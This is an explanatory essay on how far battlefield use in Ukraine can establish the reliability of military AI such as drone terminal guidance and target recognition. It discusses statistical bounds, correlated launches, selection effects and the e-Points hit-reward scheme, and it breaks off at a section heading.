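# What battlefield deployment can and cannot reveal about an AI system's reliability

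## What does reliability mean for an AI system used in war?

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that armies use in combat does one narrow job, such as steering a drone through the end of its flight, picking out vehicles in video, sorting intercepted messages, or suggesting what to strike next. Much of this software came into regular use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, a small share of the roughly two million drones the country built that year. These figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Makers advertise such products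 as combat-proven, and governments cite results from the front when they choose what to buy. Both assume that a system that has come through combat is reliable.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure, for a given period, under given conditions, according to Adams in *Reliability*, a short NASA explainer. A statement of reliability needs all four parts, because the probability can't be interpreted without the function, the period and the conditions. Adams's example is an aircraft navigation set with a probability of 0.9991 of operating as required for the next 10 hours in flight.

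The period matters because two products with the same average lifetime can have different chances of surviving a given mission. Adams compares two hypothetical products that each last 100 hours on average. One fails at a constant rate, so its chance of surviving a 10-hour mission is e^(−10/100), or 0.905. The other's lifetimes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 hours, and its chance is 0.988. The first product therefore fails on such a mission about eight times as often. For things that act on demand, like a car starter, engineers count demands instead of hours, and an attack drone that destroys itself on impact has only one. A reliability statement should still include dates, because a success rate measured in March reflects conditions at the front that month.

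Electropedia's *reliability* entry, from the international standards body for electrical engineering, lists the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance as examples of conditions that affect an item's reliability. In war, an opponent is also trying to make the item fail. The item's function can be hard to define too. Adams warns that one person's success may be another's failure. For example, people could disagree about whether a drone succeeded if it hit a tank but the tank could still drive away.

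### Four kinds of system

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, is software that steers a drone through its last approach after an operator has chosen the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a version that costs $50 to $100, consisting of a camera and a small computer board that fit on a common type of drone. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and the software tracks the truck and flies the drone into it. This helps because the radio link between pilot and drone tends to fail close to the target, where jammers, hills and buildings interfere with the signal.

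With terminal guidance, a person still identifies the target, whereas automatic target recognition detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as possible targets. ZIR, another Ukrainian product that CSIS describes, marks infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks in a drone's camera view from about a kilometre away.

A decision-support system is separate from any single weapon, and it gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Ukraine's Delta does the gathering, putting reports from drones, satellites, microphones and text messages on one digital map that unit commanders can open on a tablet. In early 2025, CSIS expected such tools to start proposing prioritised targets soon.

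Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, can do the reading for such a system. For example, Griselda, a Ukrainian text-analysis platform, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out the important details and passes them to Delta. Its founder estimates that it removes 99 percent of the human labour. Language models also have their own kind of failure, plausible false statements known as hallucinations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists hallucinations among the problems that set AI apart from older military technology.

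Different kinds of AI systems used in war have different intended functions, so a reliability figure for one kind does not carry over to another. For example, a guidance module works correctly if it reaches the object its pilot marked, even if that object was a burnt-out wreck, but recognition software fails if it labels the same wreck a working tank.

### One drone, from launch to effect

An engagement is one use of a system against one target, from launch (or, for decision-support software, from the moment it nominates a target) to the outcome. After the crew launches a small first-person-view drone, for example, the pilot flies it towards the target area by radio, steering by live video from its nose camera. Jamming, bad weather, a power line or a dead battery may stop it on the way. If it arrives, the pilot finds and marks the target, and the guidance software locks on, which means it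 tracks the target and takes over the flying. The drone may still miss, its charge may not explode, or the explosion may not put the target out of action. VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine, can bring a drone to a tank but cannot guarantee a strike on the weak point that would destroy the tank.

Suppose a unit launches 100 such drones, with these invented but convenient results:

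| Stage | Drones | Share of all launches | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100% | – |
| Reached the area | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Locked on | 40 | 40% | 67% |
| Hit the target | 30 | 30% | 75% |
| Disabled the target | 20 | 20% | 67% |

The hit rate is 30 percent when computed over all drones launched, 50 percent over those that reached the area, and 75 percent over those that locked on. The number of hits is the same each time, and only the denominator changes. The share of launches that disable a target is lower still, at 20 percent.

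None of these figures is false, and the right one depends on who is asking. A programmer working on the tracking code wants the 75 percent, since that is the stretch of flight the code controls. A commander who needs a vehicle stopped wants the 20 percent, which means five launches per disabled target on average. The table also puts a ceiling on what better tracking can do: if every locked-on drone hit, the unit would get 40 hits instead of 30, because 60 of its drones never locked on at all. (Software that can lock on from further away, outside the range of a jammer, would help with those 60 too, so its benefit need not stop at the last stage.)

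Adams recommends giving a range with any single estimate, to show how far chance alone could have moved it. With 30 hits in 40 lock-ons, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent. With 30 hits in 100 launches, it runs from about 22 to 40 percent. The two ranges do not overlap, so the choice of denominator changes the hit rate more than chance would here. Both intervals are also too narrow, because they treat each launch as independent, and drones that fly into the same jammer on the same afternoon tend to fail together.

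Real success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt and a success. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, tracked results during six months on a Ukrainian drone team. His drones had no AI guidance, so his figures provide a useful baseline, although they cover only one team in one sector with heavy fighting. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated. Including missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference lowered the rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies roughly 43 to 115 declined requests for every 100 sorties flown. In about another 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed to explode. Jajcay counts these as failures, but counting every impact as a success would raise the rate to about 53 percent. A count that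 begins at take-off also leaves out the quarter of drones that faults kept on the ground. CSIS's summary gives a rate of 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation but does not define an attempt.

### Four things "it works" can mean

A soldier, a salesman and a minister can all say that a system works in combat and mean different things by it.

The most modest claim about an AI system's reliability is that it functioned, meaning that the software ran in the field, locked on when the pilot flipped the switch, or produced its list of targets. A log or a pilot's screen is enough to establish this.

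A stronger claim is that the system hit, meaning that the munition struck the point at which a person or a system had aimed it. This is what terminal guidance is meant to do. For decision support, a hit is mostly evidence about another weapon. If a shell lands on the proposed coordinates, that is evidence that the gun was accurate, but it does not show whether the proposal was good.

Another claim is that the system hit the right thing. Checking this requires knowing the ground truth, meaning what the target actually was. Testers use two measures, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) includes among its metrics for AI models. Precision is the share of objects flagged by the software that really are targets. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags. If it flags 50 objects, 40 of them enemy vehicles, in an area that holds 80 enemy vehicles, its precision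 is 80 percent and its recall is 50 percent. Strikes can at best provide evidence about precision, since an army does not strike vehicles that nobody noticed.

The last claim is that the system did better than the alternative, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, expects users to judge an AI system against the performance they had before it arrived. A count of hits cannot settle this, because a drone can work and hit the right target yet add very little, as Jajcay's record shows. Most of his team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone had already struck. Less than a tenth of all missions achieved something only a first-person-view drone could do. Each sortie cost about $500 in materiel, while a mortar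 shell costs under $100.

Any of the four claims can be true of a system even if the claims before it are not. For example, a drone that misses two times in three may still be better than sending infantry across open ground.

### From the laboratory to the front

In peacetime, militaries test a system in stages before fielding it. Developers first try the software on stored data and in simulation. Developmental testing then checks whether the assembled system meets its specification, and in operational testing, real users try the finished system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual adds requirements for AI. Testers must hold back an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, including examples unlike the training data. They must also evaluate the operator and the machine together, and continue testing after fielding because both the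 model and the threat change. The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. Procedures for generative AI are to follow when those procedures mature.

How much testing is enough depends on the context, including urgency, according to the National Academies, and urgency is high in war. In the United States, the office that oversees operational testing has shrunk. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives its authorised civilian positions as 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later, and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. When a system gets little testing before fielding, judgments of its reliability have to rely more on its combat record.

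Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale, rank a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. On the Department of Defense's list, level 4 is a component that works in the laboratory, level 7 is a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, level 8 is a finished system qualified through tests, and level 9, the highest, is a system "proven through successful mission operations". Unlike the engineering definition of reliability, level 9 requires success without specifying how often the system must succeed, over what period, or under what conditions.

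Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, object that the scale suits hardware better than AI. They argue that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike those it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. The scale also doesn't cover the quality of the training data, or whether operators trust the system too much or too little. Their argument applies at level 9 as well. Recognition software trained mostly on desert scenes could complete many successful missions in a desert and keep its rating even if it then performed poorly in a jungle. Browne and Bailey propose adding five criteria to the scale, including data readiness and "justified confidence", meaning trust that rests on test results across many scenarios. They mostly don't specify what a system must achieve to meet these criteria, and they concede that complete confidence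 is impossible. Their criticism of the scale is stronger than their proposed additions, and it holds even if those additions prove inadequate.

An assurance case shows more explicitly what a system's record supports by setting out a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for concrete evidence to support it, and writing down the considerations that would undermine it, called "defeaters". For a guidance module, the claim might be that in at least seven of ten daylight lock-ons on one sector of the front during one spring, it brought the drone to the vehicle its pilot had marked. The evidence would be the log of every lock-on. An obvious defeater would be that crews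 kept only the videos of successful strikes. According to the guidebook, overall confidence in such a case is hard to calculate, but whoever writes one must at least specify which claim the evidence supports.

Combat use can serve as evidence in a case like this. The question is how strongly, if at all, it supports each of the four claims: that the system functioned, that it hit, that it hit the right thing, and that it did better than the alternative.

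## What does combat show that tests cannot?

Testers on a range have to decide beforehand what might go wrong. They choose the jammers, the weather and the objects that stand in for enemy vehicles. The crew is usually rested, and the engineer who wrote the software may be nearby. In combat, the enemy chooses many of the conditions and wants the system to fail. This difference is the main argument people give for treating combat as an evaluation.

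Combat can reveal interference that testers might overlook, such as jamming by friendly forces. CSIS describes two kinds of jammer that Russian forces use: portable sets that cut radio links within 200 to 300 metres of something valuable, and generator-powered equipment that covers much larger areas. Testers could imitate both on a range. They would be less likely to imitate Ukraine's own jammers, which are easy to leave off a list of enemy threats. Those jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of the country's drone forces.

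Target recognition software has to work despite decoys and poor visibility. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and fog, snow and darkness reduce what a camera can see. CSIS concludes that such software performs well in controlled environments but loses precision in real war.

Combat also tests the crews. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Pilots fly with signal delays of two to three seconds, while the enemy may be trying to find and kill them. If the pilot alone makes that much difference, a trial flown by the maker's best pilot is weak evidence of how the drone will perform in an ordinary unit.

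Under stress, operators can make serious mistakes even when their equipment works properly. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis air-defence system had performed as designed and that the operators had misread ambiguous signals. Aegis could have passed a test on its own without revealing this risk. Kreps also worries that good results in military exercises, where allied forces now try out decision-support software, may overstate a system's readiness because exercises lack the stress and unpredictability of a real adversary.

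Combat also shows supply and repair problems that a demonstration with one well-prepared drone leaves out. Faults can keep drones on the ground, as they did on Jajcay's team. CSIS reports that fitting the ZIR recognition module to a new model of drone requires manual adjustment and can take up to a month.

Failures that nobody has imagined are the hardest to test for. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, the Russia specialist Samuel Bendett says that Russia had planned to try out much of its new uncrewed equipment in exercises during 2022. Then it invaded Ukraine, and the war required a very different approach. Bendett adds that the cycle of developing and testing such systems has since shrunk from years to weeks, or several months at most.

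Once combat has exposed a problem, testers can put it into the next test. Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry team that trains recognition models, keeps a separate set of images for checking them. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, the set includes the tank in different colours, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net, according to CSIS.

### Ukraine's offer to foreign companies

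Ukrainian officials have based a programme on this argument. In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed technology incubator, opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine to foreign arms companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, said it offered "experience that simply cannot be simulated in a lab" (Desmarais, 2025, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*). Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, told Reuters that companies would learn "what is really working on the front line" (FBC News, 2025, *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*).

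Both men were promoting the scheme, and Fedorov has praised training grounds just as warmly. When fifty teams tested ground robots at one, he called the trial "the best way to understand how a system performs in real-world conditions", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms*.

Under the terms that Brave1 announced, a company sends its product to Ukraine and trains the users online. Ukrainian forces then try the product, and Brave1 promises the company a detailed report with suggested changes. It also offers to match the company with a Ukrainian manufacturer of similar technology. One strength of this evaluation is that soldiers use the product without the maker's engineers beside them.

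It is less clear how much of the testing happens in combat. Desmarais describes tests on the battlefield, but The Defense Post's *Ukraine Invites Foreign Defense Tech Firms to Test Weapons on Battlefield*, which draws on the press release, refers to trials in "near-combat conditions". According to a later account, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation drone warfare*, companies with a permit go to a proving ground, where they run the trials themselves or let Ukraine run them. Soldiers with front-line experience then recommend changes, and some companies also receive battlefield data.

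A product that has been through the scheme may never have been used against the enemy. The distinction between testing and combat use has commercial value. In technewsforg33ks' *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, Brave1 representative Hrytseniuk says companies get the chance to call their products tested and, in some cases, combat-proven. UNN's *Western arms manufacturers are lining up to test their technologies* reports that hundreds of companies have applied.

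Brave1's reports go to the companies, and the outcomes made public are mostly anecdotes. Occam Industries, a British startup that writes AI software for drones, arrived with European-made systems. Its software worked in early tests, but the equipment carrying it did not suit the front. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, and the software now runs on their drones. This result is useful, but it does not quite show that combat reveals what tests cannot, because people who knew the front found the problem before the system was used in combat. The new drones were still on their way to the front when UNITED24 Media described them.

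Brave1 has published firmer numbers from a trial it ran with the defence ministry in September 2026, again on a test course. The trial tested terminal guidance against moving ground targets, and LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) describes it as the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed and received a purchase recommendation, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням* (2026).

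In some ways such a trial is better evidence than a combat record, because every team faced the same task and pass mark and the organisers knew how many attempts were made. But each team had only three attempts. A guidance module that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of getting at least two hits in three, and one that hits only 30 percent of the time would still pass in about one trial out of five. Six passes among seven companies would be unlikely if all the modules were that weak, so as a group they probably hit more than half the time on this course. A buyer still can't tell whether any particular module passed by luck.

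### From seven jammers to a missile battery

The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, underwent a range test and flew a combat mission in 2024. Shield AI had delivered a small batch to Ukraine early that summer. At that stage, the drone coped with jamming mainly by hopping between radio frequencies and using more powerful links. Later that year, the company organised a two-part demonstration of the drone with its Hivemind software on board. CSIS's account of the demonstration is based on conversations with the company.

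Hivemind was used to estimate the drone's position when GPS was missing or unreliable. It combines readings from cameras, GPS and motion sensors to find the position, direction and speed that best fit them all, and it updates this estimate as new readings arrive. This matters for reconnaissance because an error in the drone's estimate of its own position usually also causes an error in the position it calculates for anything it observes.

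The V-BAT passed the first part of the demonstration, in which seven powerful jammers ran at the same time on a test range. CSIS doesn't give the criterion for passing. In the second part, Ukrainian forces launched the drone from about 40 km behind the front lines, flew it another 95 km into contested territory, and located a battery of Buk surface-to-air missiles. The V-BAT sent back the coordinates, which they used for a successful strike with HIMARS, an American rocket launcher.

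In the second part, Russian forces decided where to jam and how strongly. The battery's crew had good reason to hide, and they had missiles made for shooting down aircraft. The mission also required the launch, navigation, camera and radio link to work, and a rocket crew had to get coordinates it could use. A drone that flies well among seven jammers can still fail at any of the other steps.

The mission is therefore strong evidence that the system can function in combat, and the strike is evidence that its coordinates were accurate. If CSIS's account of the target is right, the drone also found the right target. The mission doesn't show whether it did better than the alternative, because no other drone flew the same mission. Shield AI told CSIS that the navigation software was crucial. However, the V-BAT can also stay up for 8 to 10 hours, which CSIS compares with one or two, and with the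 extra hours to search it might have found the battery using a simpler navigation system.

One mission also can't establish how often later missions will succeed. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a single success can't rule out a success rate as low as 5 percent, because a system that unreliable would still work on its first try one time in twenty. CSIS gives no tally of the V-BAT's other flights that year. Shield AI's engineers provided support in the field, so the mission tested the drone together with the people who knew it best. A unit that had to fix a software fault on its own might have turned back.

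Ukraine's military later ordered more than 200 drones, when Shield AI could make only 120 a year. This may well have been sensible, because a drone that sometimes finds an air-defence battery far behind the front can be worth buying before anyone knows how often it will do so. But the order reflects the buyer's judgment of the demonstration, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence of reliability.

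### What a single result can prove

A single failure can disprove some claims about a weapon. If a maker says its drone cannot lose contact under jamming, one drone losing contact disproves the claim, though even a thousand keeping contact would not fully prove it. Skydio's early drones struggled against Russian jamming in 2022, which disproved any such claim about them.

A single success can likewise disprove the claim that a system is incapable of a task. The V-BAT's mission showed that a drone of its type can get through Russian jamming and find a Buk battery. This is useful to know, particularly if sceptics thought the task impossible, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the success rate.

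Combat is good at disproving claims that a system is reliable because it exposes the system to many combinations of weather, terrain, damage and enemy action, any of which may bring out a hidden weakness. Somebody still has to notice the failure and be able to trace it. A dozen uses may be enough to reveal a serious fault, but they can't show that no serious faults remain.

A single launch cannot confirm or refute a claim such as "this module hits at least 70 percent of the time." A few hundred independent launches would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about five percentage points. Failures that are supposed to be rare are harder to measure because they take more launches to observe.

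### How many clean uses are enough?

Some failures are so serious that they must be rare. For instance, guidance software might switch from the vehicle its pilot marked to a civilian car, or recognition software might label an ambulance as a military truck. Even a small chance of error adds up in a large war. If each of the roughly two million drones that Ukraine built in 2024 had flown once with software that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error per flight, there would have been about 200 errors.

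Suppose a unit has used a system n times and has never seen a particular failure. If the failure has probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

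After 300 uses without a failure, the unit can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is under 1 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. If the system has failed once in n uses, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, so the unit needs around 475 uses to show a rate under 1 percent.

Combat has a serious advantage over testing in the number of flights it provides. Hardly any test programme could afford 30,000 flights with expendable drones. But that total covers many different products. According to the defence ministry, Ukrainian units already use more than 70 types of system with AI and machine vision to strike targets, and a clean record for one type does not show that the others are reliable.

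Lack of independence is an even bigger problem. Drones that fly in the same place and the same week share jammers, weather, batteries and often pilots, so each new launch adds less information than it seems to. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of launches by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. The correlation is 0 if the drones in a group succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

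If 1,000 launches fall into 20 groups of 50, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The launches then provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. The next table applies the same correction to the 3/n rule. This is only an approximation, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

| Uses without a failure | Upper bound if all are independent | Upper bound in groups of 50, correlation 0.1 |
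|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Adding launches to the same groups soon adds little evidence. With a correlation of 0.1, a group is worth at most 10 independent launches, however large it gets, so 20 groups are worth at most 200. The same 1,000 launches spread over 100 groups of 10 would be worth about 530. As evidence of reliability, the number of places and weeks a record covers therefore matters more than its total number of launches. The 0.1 is only illustrative, and the real correlation could be much higher on a front where one new jammer can stop every drone in a sector.

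Fast software updates are valuable in a war, but they complicate the count further because results recorded before an update come from the old software. Kreps notes that developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map, pushed changes into the live system within days. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, after which its team updates every sensor remotely.

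If a unit uses a system 200 times a week without failure and receives a new version every two weeks, it has 10,400 clean uses after a year. Treating those uses as independent would put the failure rate below 0.03 percent. But each version has only 400 uses, enough for a bound of 0.75 percent. Which figure applies depends on what changed. A new colour for the box on the pilot's screen probably has no effect on tracking, but retraining a recognition model can change its answers on images the engineers never meant to affect. Counting uses of earlier versions requires an argument that the update could not have affected the failure in question.

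### Beyond the reach of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before they put AI on drones. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software for uses such as flight control, where designers may want a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy running continuously would fail on average once every 10 billion hours or so, which is more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

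Fixing faults as they turn up does not solve this problem. In principle, testers can plot how the failure rate falls with each fix and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for one program from an earlier experiment. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. At that pace, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would be so rare that finding it would take around 340,000 years.

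Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the versions failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can also miss such a correlation. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, although the true rate was hundreds of times higher than independence would imply. They conclude that in experiments with such extremely reliable software, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

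Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, reached a similar view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, where he calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. He concedes that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. His position is compatible with that of Butler and Finelli, who object only to claims of extremely high reliability.

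Attack drones are far from that level of reliability. Butler and Finelli classify anything that fails more than once in a thousand hours as low reliability, and a weapon that misses half its targets falls well within that category. Ordinary testing or a well-kept combat log can measure its hit rate. Their argument matters for rare, serious errors and for any claim that a system is safe because nothing terrible has happened yet.

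On a NASA page he curated, Butler recommended formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This could work for parts of a drone's flight software. It is much harder for target recognition, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tank.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that take in few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Recognition software comes close to this if testers feed it recorded images, which Ukraine has in large numbers. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to allied governments and defence companies. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may also train models on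 combat data inside a protected Ukrainian system.

With correct labels, a computer could check 30,000 such images in an afternoon. But the correlation problem comes back, because successive frames of one video are nearly identical. 30,000 frames from a few dozen flights provide little more evidence than a few dozen independent images. The enemies in the recordings were also hiding from whatever was looking for them that day, and they can't react to the new software.

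## Which uses are counted, and what are they compared with?

A combat record that covers thousands of launches can still give the wrong success rate if those launches differ systematically from the ones left out. This selection effect can start before launch, because commanders decide which missions to fly and have good reason to prefer those that look likely to succeed. Jajcay's team, for example, turned down many requests because of weather, faults or interference.

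The enemy also affects which missions take place. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. An attack normally brings more soldiers into the open, so the most likely reason for the fall is that the drones could not see them. A drone model that reached the front in a clear fortnight would build up a better record than one that arrived in a foggy fortnight.

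New equipment also tends to go to good units. In Ukraine's supply system, units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment, so more effective units can order more advanced equipment, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explains in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. CSIS's interviewees said skilled pilots succeed roughly three times as often as ordinary crews. If skilled pilots got a new guidance module first, the module could appear to triple the hit rate even if it had no effect.

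A flight that ends early may leave no record. If a crew loses its video link after a kilometre, it has no film of the outcome, and in a busy week nobody may write the flight down. Film of successes is also more likely to be kept. Suppose 30 of 100 launches hit, and crews save the film of 90 percent of the hits but only 20 percent of the misses. The archive then holds 27 hits and 14 misses, which gives a success rate of 66 percent instead of the true 30 percent.

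### Wald and the missing aircraft

The best-known example of a selection effect comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers want to armour their bombers where the returning planes have the most holes, mostly on the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there have not come back.

Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that there is very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice on what the military should do. However, W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the research group where Wald worked, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts of planes with the most hits. He added that Wald had worked out how to estimate each part's vulnerability from the planes that returned.

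Wald wrote *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* around 1943, and the Center for Naval Analyses published it in 1980. In his first example, 400 planes go into combat and 20 don't come back. Of the 380 that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and 8 have between three and five. Someone who looked only at the returning planes would see that all 60 planes with hits survived, and might conclude that hits are harmless.

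Wald wants to find q, the probability that a plane survives a hit, which he assumes here to be the same for every hit. He imagines that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. The planes that really returned with one hit are a fraction q of those that would have returned with one hit in the imaginary case. Dividing their number by q therefore gives the size of the whole group, including the planes that went down. Planes with two hits had to survive twice, so he divides their number by q², and so on. Together these groups must equal all the planes that took any hits. That is 20 percent of the force, since 80 percent returned untouched and Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every missing plane:

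0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of bringing down the plane. Analysts later used Wald's methods on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

The calculation depends on knowing how many planes set out. Without that number, Wald could not have worked out what share of them were hit or solved the equation. It also depends on why the missing planes were lost. If engine trouble had brought down 10 of the 20 missing planes before the enemy hit them, the same method would put the chance of a hit being fatal at 8 or 9 percent. To correct its record this way, a drone unit would need the total number of launches and at least a rough idea of what happened to each drone it lost.

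### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has a very large record of drone strikes because it rewards units for uploading videos of them. The government first tried the scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, in 2024. Analysts in Kyiv check the videos, decide whether each target was destroyed or only hit, and award points. In mid-2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Units spend the points in Brave1's online shop.

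The points-for-kills scheme now covers about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and each strike was recorded, according to an announcement by the President of Ukraine (2026).

Reviewed video is much better evidence that a particular strike happened than a unit's own word. Someone outside the unit has watched the video, and each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In the case the article describes, the second video came from a surveillance drone, which matters because an attack drone's own picture cuts out on impact.

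However, units earn nothing for submitting misses, so the scheme counts hits but not launches. Suppose one drone model has 900 confirmed hits from 9,000 launches and another has 300 from 1,000. The second model hits three times as often, but a list of confirmed hits would rank it lower. The record also leaves out hits that nobody filmed, which are probably more common in bad weather and in units with no surveillance drone to spare. Even when a hit is filmed, the video does not necessarily show whether the pilot or the software was steering at the end.

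The ministry says the scheme gives the state "objective data" on how well products perform, and that it uses this data, along with other records, to set requirements for central purchasing. It is fair to call the data objective for confirmed hits, but not for success rates.

Rewards also change what units do. Mykhailo Fedorov, who set up the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes". He told Politico in 2025, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, that raising the reward for hitting an infantryman from two points to six doubled the number of kills within a month. The reward later rose to 12. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said the later shift towards infantry happened because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was relying more on small groups of soldiers. If Ukrainian drones hit fewer tanks this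 year than last, that may only mean that fewer tanks were within reach and units had less reason to look for them.

One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already out of action to earn more points. Disabled vehicles are easier to hit than moving ones, so attacking them would also make the technology look better. A commander quoted in the Guardian's report *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* plays down the problem, saying that once the Russians launch an offensive, "the competition stops" and everyone works together, whatever points are on offer. Both accounts may be right, in which case the distortion is mainly a problem between offensives.

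In 2026 the ministry added a points multiplier for innovative uses of uncrewed systems, which it announced in *Updated e-Points system*. The multiplier may help good ideas spread, but a drone with new software could earn more points than an ordinary one for the same hit, so point totals are a poor way to compare new technology with old. Brave1 also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes Ukrainian military technology and, as UNITED24 Media reports, verifies the hits.

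This selection can also skew new software, because Ukraine trains AI models on the data from confirmed strikes. A recognition model trained only on such strikes would be trained on many vehicles that drones had found and few that had hidden successfully.

### Different missions, different results

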